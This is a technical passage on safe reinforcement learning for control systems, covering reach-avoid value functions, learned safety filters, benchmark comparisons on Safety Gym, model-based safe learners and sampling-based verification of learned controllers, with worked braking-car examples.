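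Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends immediately and only the present margin counts. This gives credit for being safe now, and the credit can hide a failure that is still to come. If γ = 0.9, the present margin is 5 and the best available successor has value −0.1, the update gives

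0.1 · 5 + 0.9 · (−0.1) = +0.41

The state counts as safe even though no input can prevent failure. The error always goes in this direction because the present margin is never smaller than the worst future margin, so mixing it in can only raise the value. The learned safe set therefore contains the true safe set plus some states from which failure is unavoidable.

The size of the error depends on γ. The table shows the discounted equation's results for the braking car, with a deceleration of 8 m/s² and half-second steps. The car's actual stopping distance from 20 m/s is 25 m.

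| γ | Updates needed to cut an error of 100 m to 1 cm | Distance from which 20 m/s counts as safe | Impact speed when braking from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88 | 20.0 m | 9.0 m/s |
| 0.99 | 917 | 24.5 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 0.999 | 9,206 | 24.9 m | 0.9 m/s |

A γ closer to 1 makes the labels more accurate but slows convergence. The discount applies at every step, so a controller with shorter steps needs a larger γ. With γ = 0.99 and 0.05-second steps, the distance that counts as safe drops from 24.5 m to 21.2 m.

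Three papers from 2026 continue work on this equation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* gives a contraction theorem for a discounted Q-function and notes that the discounted equation approaches the original one as γ approaches 1. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* criticises Fisac and colleagues for inserting the discount ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* proposes a different contraction meant to leave the boundary V = 0 unchanged, and reports that the boundaries matched Hamilton-Jacobi solutions in numerical tests. Such an operator would remove the errors in the third column of the table, but not the errors of a network trained to approximate the value function.

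*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another variant, a discounted equation that assumes the worst allowed disturbance acts against the control. Learning from this equation requires choosing the disturbances during training, which is easy in a simulator. On a real road, disturbances such as friction can't be chosen.

### Reaching a safe target

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues found a related problem in which the discount errs on the safe side. The controller must reach a target set without failing on the way. Let m(x) be a target margin, which is non-negative exactly inside the target. With signs chosen so that positive values are good, their discounted equation is

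V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ l(x), m(x) } + γ min{ l(x), max{ m(x), max over u of V(next x) } }

An episode that ends before the car reaches the target now counts as a failure. Outside the target, m is negative, so the added term lowers the value instead of raising it. For every γ below 1, the set of states with V ≥ 0 lies inside the true reach-avoid set, and under mild assumptions the two sets coincide in the limit as γ approaches 1. Q-learning on a finite table converges to this solution under the usual conditions.

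For the braking car, let the target be any speed below 1 m/s, with m = 1 − v. With half-second steps and γ = 0.99, the equation requires 25.6 m of road at 20 m/s, slightly more than the true 25 m. With γ = 0.9, it rules out 20 m/s even on an empty road, because the target is too many steps away. The guarantee also ends once the system reaches the target. Some states outside the safe set can reach the target before they fail, so the designer has to choose a target where the system can stay safe afterwards, such as standing still.

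Neither convergence theorem covers neural networks. A table stores a separate value for each cell, but a network uses the same parameters for all states, so an update at one state changes the values at others. Training also reduces the average error over visited states, while the contraction argument is about the largest error over all states.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues therefore treat the trained network as an untrusted oracle. A supervisor checks the network's policy by predicting the system's trajectory, and lets the policy control the system only if it passes. This can restore the guarantee of zero violations, but the prediction needs a model, so model errors matter as much as they do in model predictive shielding.

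### Filters trained by Q-learning

A safety filter can also use a learned Q-function, letting an action through if its value is above a threshold and otherwise substituting the action with the highest value. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, wanted to train such a filter with ordinary Q-learning, which adds up rewards, so they designed a reward whose sum has the right sign:

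- between 0 and 1 at each safe step, increasing with the distance from failure
- −1/(γ^t (1 − γ)) on entering the failure set at step t
- −1 for each step inside the failure set

The penalty grows with t to cancel the discount. With γ = 0.9, a car that crashes at step 20 can first collect safe-step rewards worth up to 8.8. A fixed crash penalty of 10 would shrink to 1.2 after discounting, so the car could still score +7.6. The growing penalty is still worth 10 after discounting, which brings the score below −1.2. Trajectories that never fail always score above zero, so a threshold of zero separates safe states from states where failure is unavoidable.

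With the exact optimal Q-function, a system that starts in the safe set and follows the filter provably stays there. Any action that leads out of the safe set has a negative value, and the filter accepts a negative value only when every action has one. This never happens inside the safe set, where at least one action has a nonnegative value. The proof requires deterministic dynamics and training episodes long enough to include the failure, since a car that can no longer avoid a crash never receives the penalty if the episode ends first.

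Sue and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is lost when the Q-function is approximate, so they raise the threshold to compensate. They searched over settings in a simulation of a simple car that must steer around a central obstacle. The search gave a threshold of 67.38, with no violations in ten runs of 100 episodes each. The same filter protected policies that had not trained with it, except for one that stayed safe in only 98.8 per cent of episodes.

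The method was then applied to a soft silicone limb whose bending angle had to stay below 30°. The filter was trained in a simulator that was fitted to recorded data and had a typical error of about 15°. On the real limb, the filter needed a threshold of 90 to work, which made it very conservative. The right threshold can't be calculated from the theorem, so an engineer has to find it in trials where the filter may still fail.

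A filter can adjust a policy's actions instead of switching abruptly between two policies. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) train a network that adds a correction to the actions of a fixed task policy, with an adjustable weight that sets how strongly it intervenes. They acknowledge that learned filters avoid an explicit model but give up guarantees. Filters can also obstruct the task. Zhang and colleagues describe learners that get stuck near the edge of the safe region because the task policy and the recovery policy conflict, and Sue and colleagues warn of similar deadlocks.

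### Filters that query a simulator

The implicit safe set algorithm keeps a guarantee without using equations of motion. Zhao, He and Liu (2021), in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for robots that move in a plane and must avoid obstacles. The algorithm sends a state and an action to a black-box simulator and receives the next state. It evaluates safety with an index φ that is zero or negative in the region it protects, so −φ plays the part of a barrier function. For an obstacle at distance d that the robot must keep at least d_min away from,

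φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k · (rate of change of d)

Before training, the designer chooses σ, n and k so that some available action can always stop φ from rising. A sufficient condition is

n(σ + d_min^n + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ a / v_max

where v_max is the greatest speed relative to the obstacle and a is the greatest deceleration. For the braking car with n = 1, negligible σ and d_min, v_max = 20 m/s and a = 8 m/s², this gives k ≥ 2.5 s. Then φ = 2.5v − d, and the filter protects the same region as the barrier h = d − 2.5v, which requires 50 m at 20 m/s. With n = 2, as in the experiments by Zhao, He and Liu, the condition requires k ≥ 500, and the car would need 100 m.

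During operation, the filter simulates the proposed action and accepts it if φ does not rise, or if φ stays at or below zero. Otherwise it tries actions increasingly far from the proposal, in several directions, until it finds a safe one. It then repeatedly halves the interval between unsafe and safe actions to locate the boundary, and applies the safe action nearest to the proposal. Suppose the policy proposes coasting at 50 m and 20 m/s, with a time step of 0.1 s. The filter tries braking at 1, 2, 4 and 8 m/s², finds that only 8 is safe, and then locates the boundary at about 7.84 m/s². Each attempt requires one simulator call, and in tests by Zhao, He and Liu, simulation took 98 per cent of the computing time.

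They prove that a robot starting in the protected region never leaves it, under these conditions:

- speeds, accelerations and turn rates are bounded, and the robot can realise every combination of relative acceleration and turn rate within the bounds
- the time step is vanishingly small
- at most one obstacle is critical at a time
- the motion is deterministic, and the simulator reproduces it

Zhao, He and Liu consider their assumptions easy to meet, but a robot in a crowd would break the third condition, because avoiding one pedestrian may bring it closer to another. Choosing k also requires a and v_max, so the designer has to know the braking figure even though the filter never uses the equations of motion.

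The task policy can be any neural network, because the theorem concerns only the filter. Zhao, He and Liu suggest replacing the simulator with a learned network to save computing time. The filter would then have to allow for that network's error, which the current theorem does not do.

### Q-learning on an abstraction that nobody builds

Lavaei and colleagues prove a guarantee for Q-learning on a continuous system with random disturbances. Their learner divides the state space into cells but never computes the probabilities of moving between them. For the heated room, the controller rounds the measured temperature to the representative point of its cell, the learner selects a heater setting, and the next measurement shows which cell the room has moved to. A small automaton tracks whether the room has met the requirement. The learner receives a reward of 1 when it has, so the expected total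 reward equals the probability of meeting the requirement.

The theorem combines the convergence of Q-learning with the error bound for grids. If the cells are small enough that TδHL ≤ ε, a convergent algorithm reaches a policy whose probability of success on the real system is within 2ε of the best possible. This guarantee requires a finite horizon T and a known upper bound on H, the Lipschitz constant of the transition density.

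Knowing H takes much less information than knowing f. For a linear system with normally distributed noise, upper limits on the sizes of the entries in the dynamics matrix and a lower limit on the noise are enough. Lavaei and colleagues also suggest estimating the transition density from recorded trajectories and using its steepest slope as H. This may underestimate H if the density changes sharply between the recorded points, which would make ε too small.

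The theorem also treats the rounded measurements as if they came from the abstraction. Each step in the abstraction starts from a cell's representative point, but the real room can start from any temperature in the cell. The two processes match exactly only if a simulator moves the state to the representative point before each step. The difference should be small when the cells are small.

With n_x cells and n_u inputs, Q-learning stores only n_x · n_u values for each time step instead of the transition matrix. With 101 cells per axis and ten inputs, the transition matrix for three state variables takes 85 TB, which is enough to store one time step's Q-table for six state variables. Q-learning therefore doubles the number of state variables that fit in a given memory, but the table still grows exponentially with that number, and the learner has to visit its cells many times.

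After a million episodes of ten steps each, the learned probabilities of staying in range compared with the optimal ones for the same grid as follows:

| Cell width δ | Room, learned | Room, optimal | Traffic, learned | Traffic, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9698 | 0.9753 | 0.9856 | 0.9995 |
| 0.02 | 0.9745 | 0.9753 | 0.9975 | 0.9995 |
| 0.05 | 0.9543 | 0.9753 | 0.9993 | 0.9995 |
| 0.1 | 0.9779 | 0.9754 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
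| 0.2 | 0.9732 | 0.9743 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |

The learned figures are the learner's own estimates, not measured success rates, which is why some exceed the optimum. In the traffic case, the finest grid gave the worst estimate. If the density runs from 0 to 20 vehicles, a cell width of 0.01 gives 2,000 cells. With two inputs and ten time steps, the table then has 40,000 values, each updated about 250 times on average. A cell width of 0.2 allows about 5,000 updates per value. Smaller cells tighten the bound but slow the learning, and the theorem doesn't give a sufficient number of episodes. In the room case, even a fully converged policy at δ = 0.01 is guaranteed only to be within 0.49 of the best probability.

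The third test uses a model of a BMW 320i with seven state variables: two for position, and one each for steering angle, speed, heading, turn rate and sideslip. The car has to steer around an accident on a two-lane highway. A grid with only 20 cells per axis would have 1.3 billion cells, so Lavaei and colleagues switched to deep deterministic policy gradient, a neural-network method. They state that it has no convergence guarantee, so the 2ε theorem does not cover the resulting controller.

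Learning also depended on intermediate rewards for progress through the automaton. The car learned in fewer than 5,000 episodes with these rewards but never succeeded in 10,000 episodes without them. Lavaei and colleagues prove that sufficiently small intermediate rewards leave the best policy unchanged. How small they must be depends on the gap in success probability between the best and second-best policies, which nobody knows before training.

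### Training without any violations

Most of these methods learn from failures. The multiplier rises only after the policy has incurred cost, and Sue and colleagues end each of the filter's training episodes when the system enters the failure set. A learner that must never fail on a physical machine therefore needs some prior knowledge before training starts.

For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 26 m from an obstacle. One of its two pedals brakes at 8 m/s² and the other does nothing. A learning algorithm can press one pedal every tenth of a second, but initially has no data showing which one brakes. Stopping takes 25 m, so after one wrong choice the car has travelled 2 m and can no longer stop in time. Any fixed rule for choosing the first pedal fails for one of the two arrangements, and a random choice fails at least half the time for one of them. No learning algorithm can remove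 this risk, because its data don't contain the necessary information.

The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists the assumptions behind methods that aim for safety throughout training. Depending on the method, these include full equations of motion, a matching simulator, known Lipschitz constants, or a policy that is already safe. Some of these methods confine the learner to a fixed region certified in advance, which takes a lot of prior knowledge. Others start from a safe policy and enlarge the permitted region as data arrive. They need less knowledge at the start but explore more cautiously.

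Suppose the engineer knows which pedal brakes and that it always delivers at least 5 m/s². The learner can then drive at 20 m/s as long as it starts braking 40 m from the obstacle. On its first stop, it measures 8 m/s² and stops 15 m short of the obstacle. If the engineer also knows that the deceleration varies by at most 0.5 m/s² from one stop to the next, the learner can start braking from the same speed 26.7 m from the obstacle next time. The safety of the first stop depends entirely on the 5 m/s² figure, which the engineer has to supply.

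## Simulation experiments comparing the approaches

The convergence theorems do not cover neural networks, so only experiments can show how safely a network-based learner behaves. Nearly all of these experiments run in simulation, where crashes do no harm and researchers can test every method on the same task.

### What the benchmarks measure

Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, set the pattern for later benchmarks. A robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box, and the simulator records a safety violation when the robot enters a hazard zone or hits an obstacle. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots and tasks, including running under a speed limit. A separate suite, safe-control-gym, lets the user disturb a robot's inputs, states and inertia, which brings it closer to what control engineers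 mean by robust safety.

Safety Gym experiments usually allow a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. If each step in violation costs 1, a robot can violate the constraints in 2.5 per cent of steps and still count as safe. The benchmark therefore tests the expected-cost definition of safety, the weakest of the three.

Learners trained without a cost constraint far exceed this budget. In *OmniSafe* (2023), four of them had costs of 46 to 205 per episode on several navigation tasks after ten million training steps. Ji and colleagues compared one such learner, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with eight model-free learners designed to stay within the budget. The table shows some of their results for PPO, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty on violations, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), with costs as multiples of the budget and rewards as fractions of PPO's reward.

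| Task | PPO cost | Lagrangian PPO reward | Lagrangian PPO cost | CPO reward | CPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 1.93 | 0.47 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Car, press buttons | 16.09 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| Four-legged "ant", press buttons | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 4.01 |
| Four-legged "doggo", drive in a circle | 33.14 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 1.22 |
| Humanoid, run under a speed limit | 38.42 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

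Across all eight constrained learners and 20 navigation tasks, 87 of the 160 final costs were over budget, compared with 4 of 48 on the six speed-limit tasks. Ji and colleagues link the difference to randomness, since the navigation tasks vary much more from one episode to the next. A speed limit is also easier to respect because a robot that runs slightly too fast can slow down within a few steps, whereas a robot heading for an obstacle may need to have braked long before, as in the braking car example.

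Some learners met the budget by doing little of the task. When the car had to press buttons, none of the eight earned more than 8 per cent of PPO's reward, and six still exceeded the budget.

These costs are measured at the end of training, so they exclude earlier violations. A Lagrangian learner's cost tends to oscillate around its budget, which allows a rough estimate of the total. Ten million steps make 10,000 episodes, so a learner that averaged a cost of 25 per episode would spend 250,000 steps in violation. On a physical robot recording 50 transitions a second, training would take 2.3 days, including 83 minutes in violation. A learner that starts far over budget would spend longer in violation.

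The implementation matters nearly as much as the algorithm. On the car's button task, Ji and colleagues measured a cost of 1.21 times the budget with their own implementation of the learner FOCOPS and 6.02 times with its original code. Three implementations of CPO gave 1.75, 3.65 and 3.30 times the budget. A twofold difference between methods in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

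Since those 2023 results, work on model-free learners has tightened the requirement. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to zero on the harder "level 2" tasks of Safety-Gymnasium and trains for 20 million steps with five random seeds. Its goal is almost-sure safety, but its comparison considers a method for best reward once the method's safety probability reaches 50 per cent. This threshold suggests that model-free learners are still far from meeting a hard constraint on these tasks.

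### Learners that fit their own model

A learner can also fit a model to its data and use the model to predict the cost of a policy before trying it. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, allow only policies π that satisfy

max over plausible models f of J_C(π, f) ≤ budget

where J_C(π, f) is the expected cost of π if f were the true dynamics. Training has two phases. In the first, the learner chooses permitted policies that lead to states where its model is most uncertain. The new data shrink the set of plausible models, so more policies become permitted. In the second phase it maximises the task reward within the enlarged set.

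As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian-process models on two tasks, a pendulum with a limit on its angular speed and a pole balanced on a cart with a limit on the cart's position. ActSafe never violated the constraints during ten episodes of exploration. A variant that used only the average model violated them, as did OPAX, an exploration method with no safety constraint, but both earned more reward than ActSafe after exploration.

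Gaussian processes become too slow with large amounts of data, so As and colleagues switched to an ensemble of neural networks for Safety Gym. The ensemble predicts the robot's future from camera images. They compared ActSafe with two other model-based learners, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag, and with the model-free CPO, using five million steps per run. ActSafe had markedly fewer safety violations than all three. LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than ActSafe but had many more violations. With the four-legged robot, ActSafe earned more reward than CPO and was safer.

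This is the fairest of the comparisons between model-based and model-free learners because it gives every method the same data. However, "safe" still means a cost below 25 per episode. Every run also began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 episodes) in which violations did not count, because an untrained network cannot predict which policies are safe. The warm-up alone would add 10,000 steps in violation at a cost of 50 per episode, which is typical of an unconstrained learner on the easier navigation tasks.

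*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the maximum over all plausible models, which is usually intractable, with a finite check. The method draws M models at random from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in every one. Suppose three sampled models of the braking car give decelerations of 6, 7 and 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the policy must start braking 33 m from the obstacle to stop in time under all three. A policy based on the average would start braking at 29 m, and if the true deceleration were 6 m/s², the car would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

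They prove that the real system stays within budget with high probability if at least one sampled model is close enough to the truth. To ensure this with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw about

M ≈ ln(1/δ) · exp( n(B²/2 + φ) )

models, where n is the state dimension, B bounds how far the true dynamics depart from the prior model, and φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. If B²/2 + φ is 3 and δ is 0.01, two state variables need about 1,900 models, four need 750,000 and seven need six billion. The learner has no grid over states, yet its guarantee again grows exponentially with the state dimension.

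The experiments used 30 sampled models. On the pendulum and the cart, the version analysed in the theorem had no constraint violations over five seeds, while a version that redraws its models after each episode had very small violations on the cart. Enforcing the constraint only on the average model again led to violations in both tasks. Thirty models were evidently enough for these two systems, though the theorem does not cover a sample that small.

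For larger tasks, Vignola and colleagues replace the sampled models with five neural networks and state that their proofs do not cover this version. They train it offline on data recorded from a policy that may be unsafe, then let it learn online. It stayed within budget in every online episode, over 25 runs on each of five tasks from Safety Gym and a second suite, including humanoid and quadruped tasks. MBPO, a model-based learner that does not account for uncertainty, exceeded the budget on some of the same tasks. They did not test a model-free baseline.

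The ablations in both papers suggest that a learned model is not enough to keep a learner safe. MBPO and the average-model variants all have one and still violate constraints. ActSafe's optimiser keeps policies away from the edge of the budget. When As and colleagues replaced it with a Lagrangian method but kept the model and the warm-up data, ActSafe was no longer safe during training. The successful versions estimate how wrong the model may be and are more cautious when the possible error is larger. The model makes this caution possible because the learner can use it to reject a policy without running it.

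### A solver that uses the structure of the dynamics

ActSafe and its successor keep an average cost within a budget. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin et al., 2026) instead approximates the safety value function V for systems far too large for a grid. Its solver assumes that the dynamics are affine in both the control and the disturbance.

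Over a short time step, V then changes almost linearly with each input, so the best setting of each input is at one end of its range. The solver can find it without the slopes of V by simulating one step with the input at each limit and comparing V at the two resulting states. For the braking car at 25 m and 20 m/s, full braking leads to the higher V, so it becomes the label for that state.

Training runs backward in time, as on a grid. The solver splits the horizon into windows and starts with the last, where V is simply the present margin l. In each window it repeats these steps:

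- label sampled states with the best inputs by comparing the two ends of each range
- train a policy network to imitate the labels
- train a value network on the safety recursion, using both the labelled inputs and short runs of the policy network
- correct the value network against simulated runs to the end of the window, with an extra penalty for states that it called safe but that failed

It then freezes the window and uses its values as the starting point for the window before it. The backward order matters because each network learns from values that no longer change.

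Feng and colleagues compared the solver with two kinds of baseline. The neural-equation solver, DeepReachMPC, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and so needs accurate slopes of V. Two members of the team had built it in 2025. The reinforcement-learning baseline for the first problem was the reach-avoid learner of Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues. For the other problems it was ISAACS, which trains a controller and an adversarial disturbance together. Feng and colleagues ran the official code for each baseline, tuned it themselves, and used five seeds per method.

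In the first problem, which has ten state variables, two cars approach each other on a narrow road partly blocked by a stranded vehicle. Both must reach their goals within eight seconds, so one has to give way early. The second is a quadrotor with 13 state variables that must fly through a one-metre gate in a wall while keeping its speed and rotation within limits. The third is an artificial network of 40 or 80 variables, one of which the controller cannot influence directly, and the task is to reach a target set. Its dynamics can be split into smaller parts, so the exact answer is known. In the table, the false-safe rate is the share of failing states that the value network labels as safe or, in the third problem, as able to reach the target. The false-unsafe rate measures the reverse error.

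| Problem and measure | Feng and colleagues' solver | Neural-equation solver | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, success from ordinary starts | 99.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Quadrotor, success from random states | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor, false-safe rate | 0.14% | 1.95% | 67.7% |
| 40 variables, false-safe rate | 2.3% | 2.6% | 23.3% |
| 40 variables, false-unsafe rate | 0.03% | 0.001% | 76.2% |
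| 80 variables, false-safe rate | 2.1% | 2.1% | 25.6% |
| 80 variables, false-unsafe rate | 0.005% | 0.000% | 78.7% |

The quadrotor's figure is only 4.8 per cent because most random states cannot be saved. A quadrotor tipped on its side, for instance, has no lift and falls past the vertical speed limit of 2 m/s in a fifth of a second. A carefully tuned planner that used the full model saved only 2.1 per cent. The solver's reported false-safe rate of 100 per cent for the passage is an artefact. Every ordinary start is truly safe, and the network labelled every one as safe. The only failures were the 286 runs in 100,000 in which the policy made errors, so every run that failed had been labelled safe.

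Feng and colleagues also calculated how much of the state space each method could certify with a failure rate of at most 1 per cent. For the passage, the solver's certificate covered all the ordinary starts and 3.8 per cent of the whole state space, close to the 5.3 per cent from which the policy succeeded. Neither baseline could certify any states for the passage or the quadrotor.

The two baselines failed in different ways. The neural-equation solver was as accurate as the new one on the 40- and 80-variable networks, where V is smooth and the horizon is only one second, but it failed on the other two problems, which have a long horizon or a boundary with sharp corners. For the quadrotor, its value function had ripples near the gate, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the wave-like functions the network needs to represent slopes well.

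The reinforcement-learning baseline failed in every experiment. With 40 variables, it labelled 23.8 per cent of the states that can reach the target as able to do so, but it gave the same label to 23.3 per cent of the states that cannot, which is no better than guessing. For the quadrotor, it classified two thirds of all states as safe, although its own policy did not keep the quadrotor safe when started from any of the states tested.

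Such a result may reveal a limit of the method, or it may mean that training never got going under settings someone else chose. Feng and colleagues blame the difficulty of learning a value, a controller and an adversary at the same time, each against a moving target. But none of these three problems includes a disturbance, so the adversary cannot be the main cause. Their ablations on the passage are more informative:

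| Version of the solver | Success in the passage |
|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7% |
| Policy trained by policy gradients instead of by labels | 81–92% |
| No extra penalty for false-safe states | 85.5% |
| No correction at the end of each window | 65.6% |
| One network for the whole horizon instead of windows | 9.3% |

The solver did little better than the baselines without the windows, but it still succeeded in most runs without the labels, the part that relies on affine dynamics. So the main problem for reinforcement learning on this task was probably passing values back reliably over 160 time steps, and the lack of a model mattered less. Training backward in windows doesn't require the equations, but it does require a fixed horizon and a simulator that can start in any state.

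The affine assumption also introduces error, because with finite time steps the best input can lie in the middle of its range. For example, a car on a narrow mountain ridge falls off at once if it can steer only hard left or hard right. Feng and colleagues prove that this error shrinks to zero with the time step and that, without disturbances, it is always conservative. Very short steps also cause problems, because more steps are needed and comparisons of V become harder to resolve. In the passage, steps of 0.05 to 0.15 s gave success rates between 93 and 100 per cent, while 0.025 s gave 82 per cent and 0.3 s gave 79 per cent.

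### Where learning without equations wins

No purely model-free learner has fewer violations than a model-based one in any of these comparisons. ActSafe's results with camera images show that image input alone does not change this. In some cases, however, a learner that only queries a simulator succeeds where a method that works on the equations would fail or could not run.

In the clearest experiment, Feng and colleagues simulated a race car. The network receives 16,390 numbers, consisting of a 128-by-128-pixel overhead image of the track and the car's speed, steering angle and other readings. Nobody has equations for how the pixels change, so the solver treats the simulator as a black box. Training on 20 tracks took about an hour. Feng and colleagues built a safety filter on the result and tested it with a deliberately poorly tuned planner at speeds of up to 10 m/s. In 50 trials of 40 seconds,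 the filtered car had no collisions on either the training tracks or three new ones, at average speeds above 9 m/s. Without the filter, the car crashed in 56 per cent of trials on the training tracks and 48 per cent on the new ones.

The figure of 16,390 overstates the difficulty. The car has only seven state variables, and the image is a clean black-and-white map drawn from its known position, without the glare or blur of a camera picture. The achievement is that one network handles tracks it was not trained on, whereas a grid solver would have to compute a new value function for each. Feng and colleagues did not run a reinforcement-learning baseline on this task, so the experiment does not show whether an ordinary learner would have succeeded.

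Their solver also did well against methods that are given the model. In a four-variable game, a car must avoid a pedestrian-like opponent that can turn faster than the car. Over 20,000 runs, the grid solver of Bui and colleagues wrongly classified 1,569 states as safe and gave 10 false alarms, while the neural solver wrongly classified 206 as safe and gave 35 false alarms. The grid solution had visible numerical artefacts where V is steep, and a finer grid might have removed some of them. In a ten-variable chase, two learned pursuers caught an evader that planned with the model in 88 per cent of 50 trials, against 36 per cent for pursuers that planned in the same way as the evader. However, the learned pursuers had trained as a team, while the planning pursuers acted independently.

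Model-free learning seems most likely to help in tasks with many contacts, such as turning an object in a robot hand. The dynamics change each time a finger touches or releases the object, and good control needs intermediate inputs, not just the minimum and maximum. Feng and colleagues say their solver cannot yet handle dexterous manipulation. They add that sampling states from the whole space works badly in high-dimensional tasks with contacts, where most sampled states would never occur. They propose collecting data by running episodes instead, as reinforcement learners already do. Safety-Gymnasium includes tasks of this kind, in which two robot hands throw and catch a ball while one finger must keep within tighter joint limits. Ji and colleagues provide model-free learners for these tasks but no model-based solver for comparison, so the expected advantage remains untested there.

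### What simulation cannot show

Most of these experiments train and test each method in the same simulator. The results therefore measure how well the method handles high dimensions, long horizons and limited data, but give almost no evidence of how it performs when the model is wrong. If the simulator overstates a car's braking, for example, further testing in that simulator will not reveal the error.

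Experimenters can deliberately introduce model errors into a simulation. In one study, As and colleagues trained a robot in one version of a task and then changed its motor gearing and the damping of the floor. Feng and colleagues let an adversary push the race car sideways and weaken its controls. Such tests help, but they cover only the errors that experimenters anticipate. Ji and colleagues warn that results from their benchmark may not carry over to complex real-world applications.

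Two of the methods have also driven small physical cars. Vignola and colleagues first recorded 25,000 transitions with a safe but slow policy, about seven minutes of driving at 60 readings a second, and trained the networks on them. The car then learned online for 75 episodes to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. A budget limited the kinetic energy it could lose in collisions but allowed light contact with the tyres. In three repetitions, the car improved on the first policy and stayed within the budget throughout, while a version that enforced the constraint only on the average prediction lost more kinetic energy in collisions.

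Feng and colleagues retrained their racing network on smaller simulated tracks and used it to filter the commands of a toy-sized car on a track not used in training. With the filter, the car completed ten laps without a collision at an average of 1.07 m/s. Without it, the car collided three times in the first lap. The filter worked despite a delay of about 50 ms and commands that differed from those in training. The car relied on a motion-capture system for its position, because its own laser scanner was too slow, and on a laptop for computing.

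The car's top speed was 1.5 m/s. Feng and colleagues had set the simulator to match, so that below this speed it uses a simple model in which the tyres do not slip. The physical laps therefore did not test the model of sliding tyres that the simulated results at 9 m/s depend on. The delay would also matter more at 9 m/s, because a car at that speed travels 45 cm in 50 ms, while the toy car travels at most 7.5 cm.

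## Checking a learned controller by sampling and by proof

Ten laps without a collision are weak evidence that a trained controller is safe. A car with a 26 per cent chance of a collision on each lap, independently of the others, would still complete ten clean laps about one time in twenty. To learn more, engineers can run many more tests or try to prove that the controller never fails from any state in some region. Testing bounds how often the controller fails, and the number of tests needed does not depend on the number of state variables. A proof covers every state in the region, but the computation it requires usually grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

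### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose an engineer draws N starting states at random, runs the controller from each one and observes no failure. If the true failure probability p were greater than ε, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)^N < (1 − ε)^N

The engineer picks a small number β and makes N large enough that (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

After N clean runs, the engineer can claim with confidence 1 − β that p is at most ε, because a controller with a higher failure probability would pass the test with probability at most β. The number of runs needed is:

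| Failure probability ε | Runs for β = 0.05 | Runs for β = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 2,292 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 23,015 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 23 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 23 billion |

For small ε, N is about ln(1/β)/ε, so making the failure probability ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence takes relatively few more. At ten seconds per run, a physical machine would take about 7,300 years to complete 23 billion runs. A simulator completing a million runs per second would take about six and a half hours.

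The state dimension does not appear in the formula because each run gives only one result, failure or no failure, however many variables describe the state. The runs estimate the average failure rate p over the starting distribution, but they do not show where the failures are. In a six-dimensional unit cube, an obstacle that fills a smaller cube of side 0.1 occupies a millionth of the space, and 2,292 random starting states would all miss it 99.8 per cent of the time. The claim that p is at most 0.01 would still be true, but a machine that started inside the obstacle would fail. In a twenty-dimensional unit cube, an obstacle can span 79 per cent of every axis and still occupy only 1 per cent of the space.

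The bound also depends on the distribution of starting states, and a machine in use may visit quite different states. Suppose a filter for the braking car has learned a safe set that corresponds to a deceleration of 8.15 m/s² instead of the true 8. If the engineer samples states uniformly from this set, with distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 40 m/s, 0.9 per cent of them lead to a collision, so a bound of 1 per cent is correct. But a task controller that always drives as fast as the filter allows will reach the edge of the learned set on every approach. The car then collides every time, at 2.7 m/s if it starts braking from 20 m/s. Safety filters are prone to this problem because they intervene only near the edge of the learned set, where a small error in the value can cause the filter to classify an unsafe state as safe.

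### Shrinking a learned set until it passes

Few learned safe sets are completely free of failures. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test a learned value function together with the policy derived from it, and they allow some failures. They keep only the states whose learned value is at least δ. Raising δ removes the states closest to the learned boundary first. They then draw N states from the remaining set, simulate the policy from each and count the failures, k. With confidence 1 − β, the policy fails from at most a share ε of the set if

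sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if each run fails with probability ε. With k = 0 only the first term remains, which gives the rule for clean runs. For β = 10⁻¹⁰, 10,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.23 per cent, and ten failures in 10,000 runs raise it to about 0.5 per cent.

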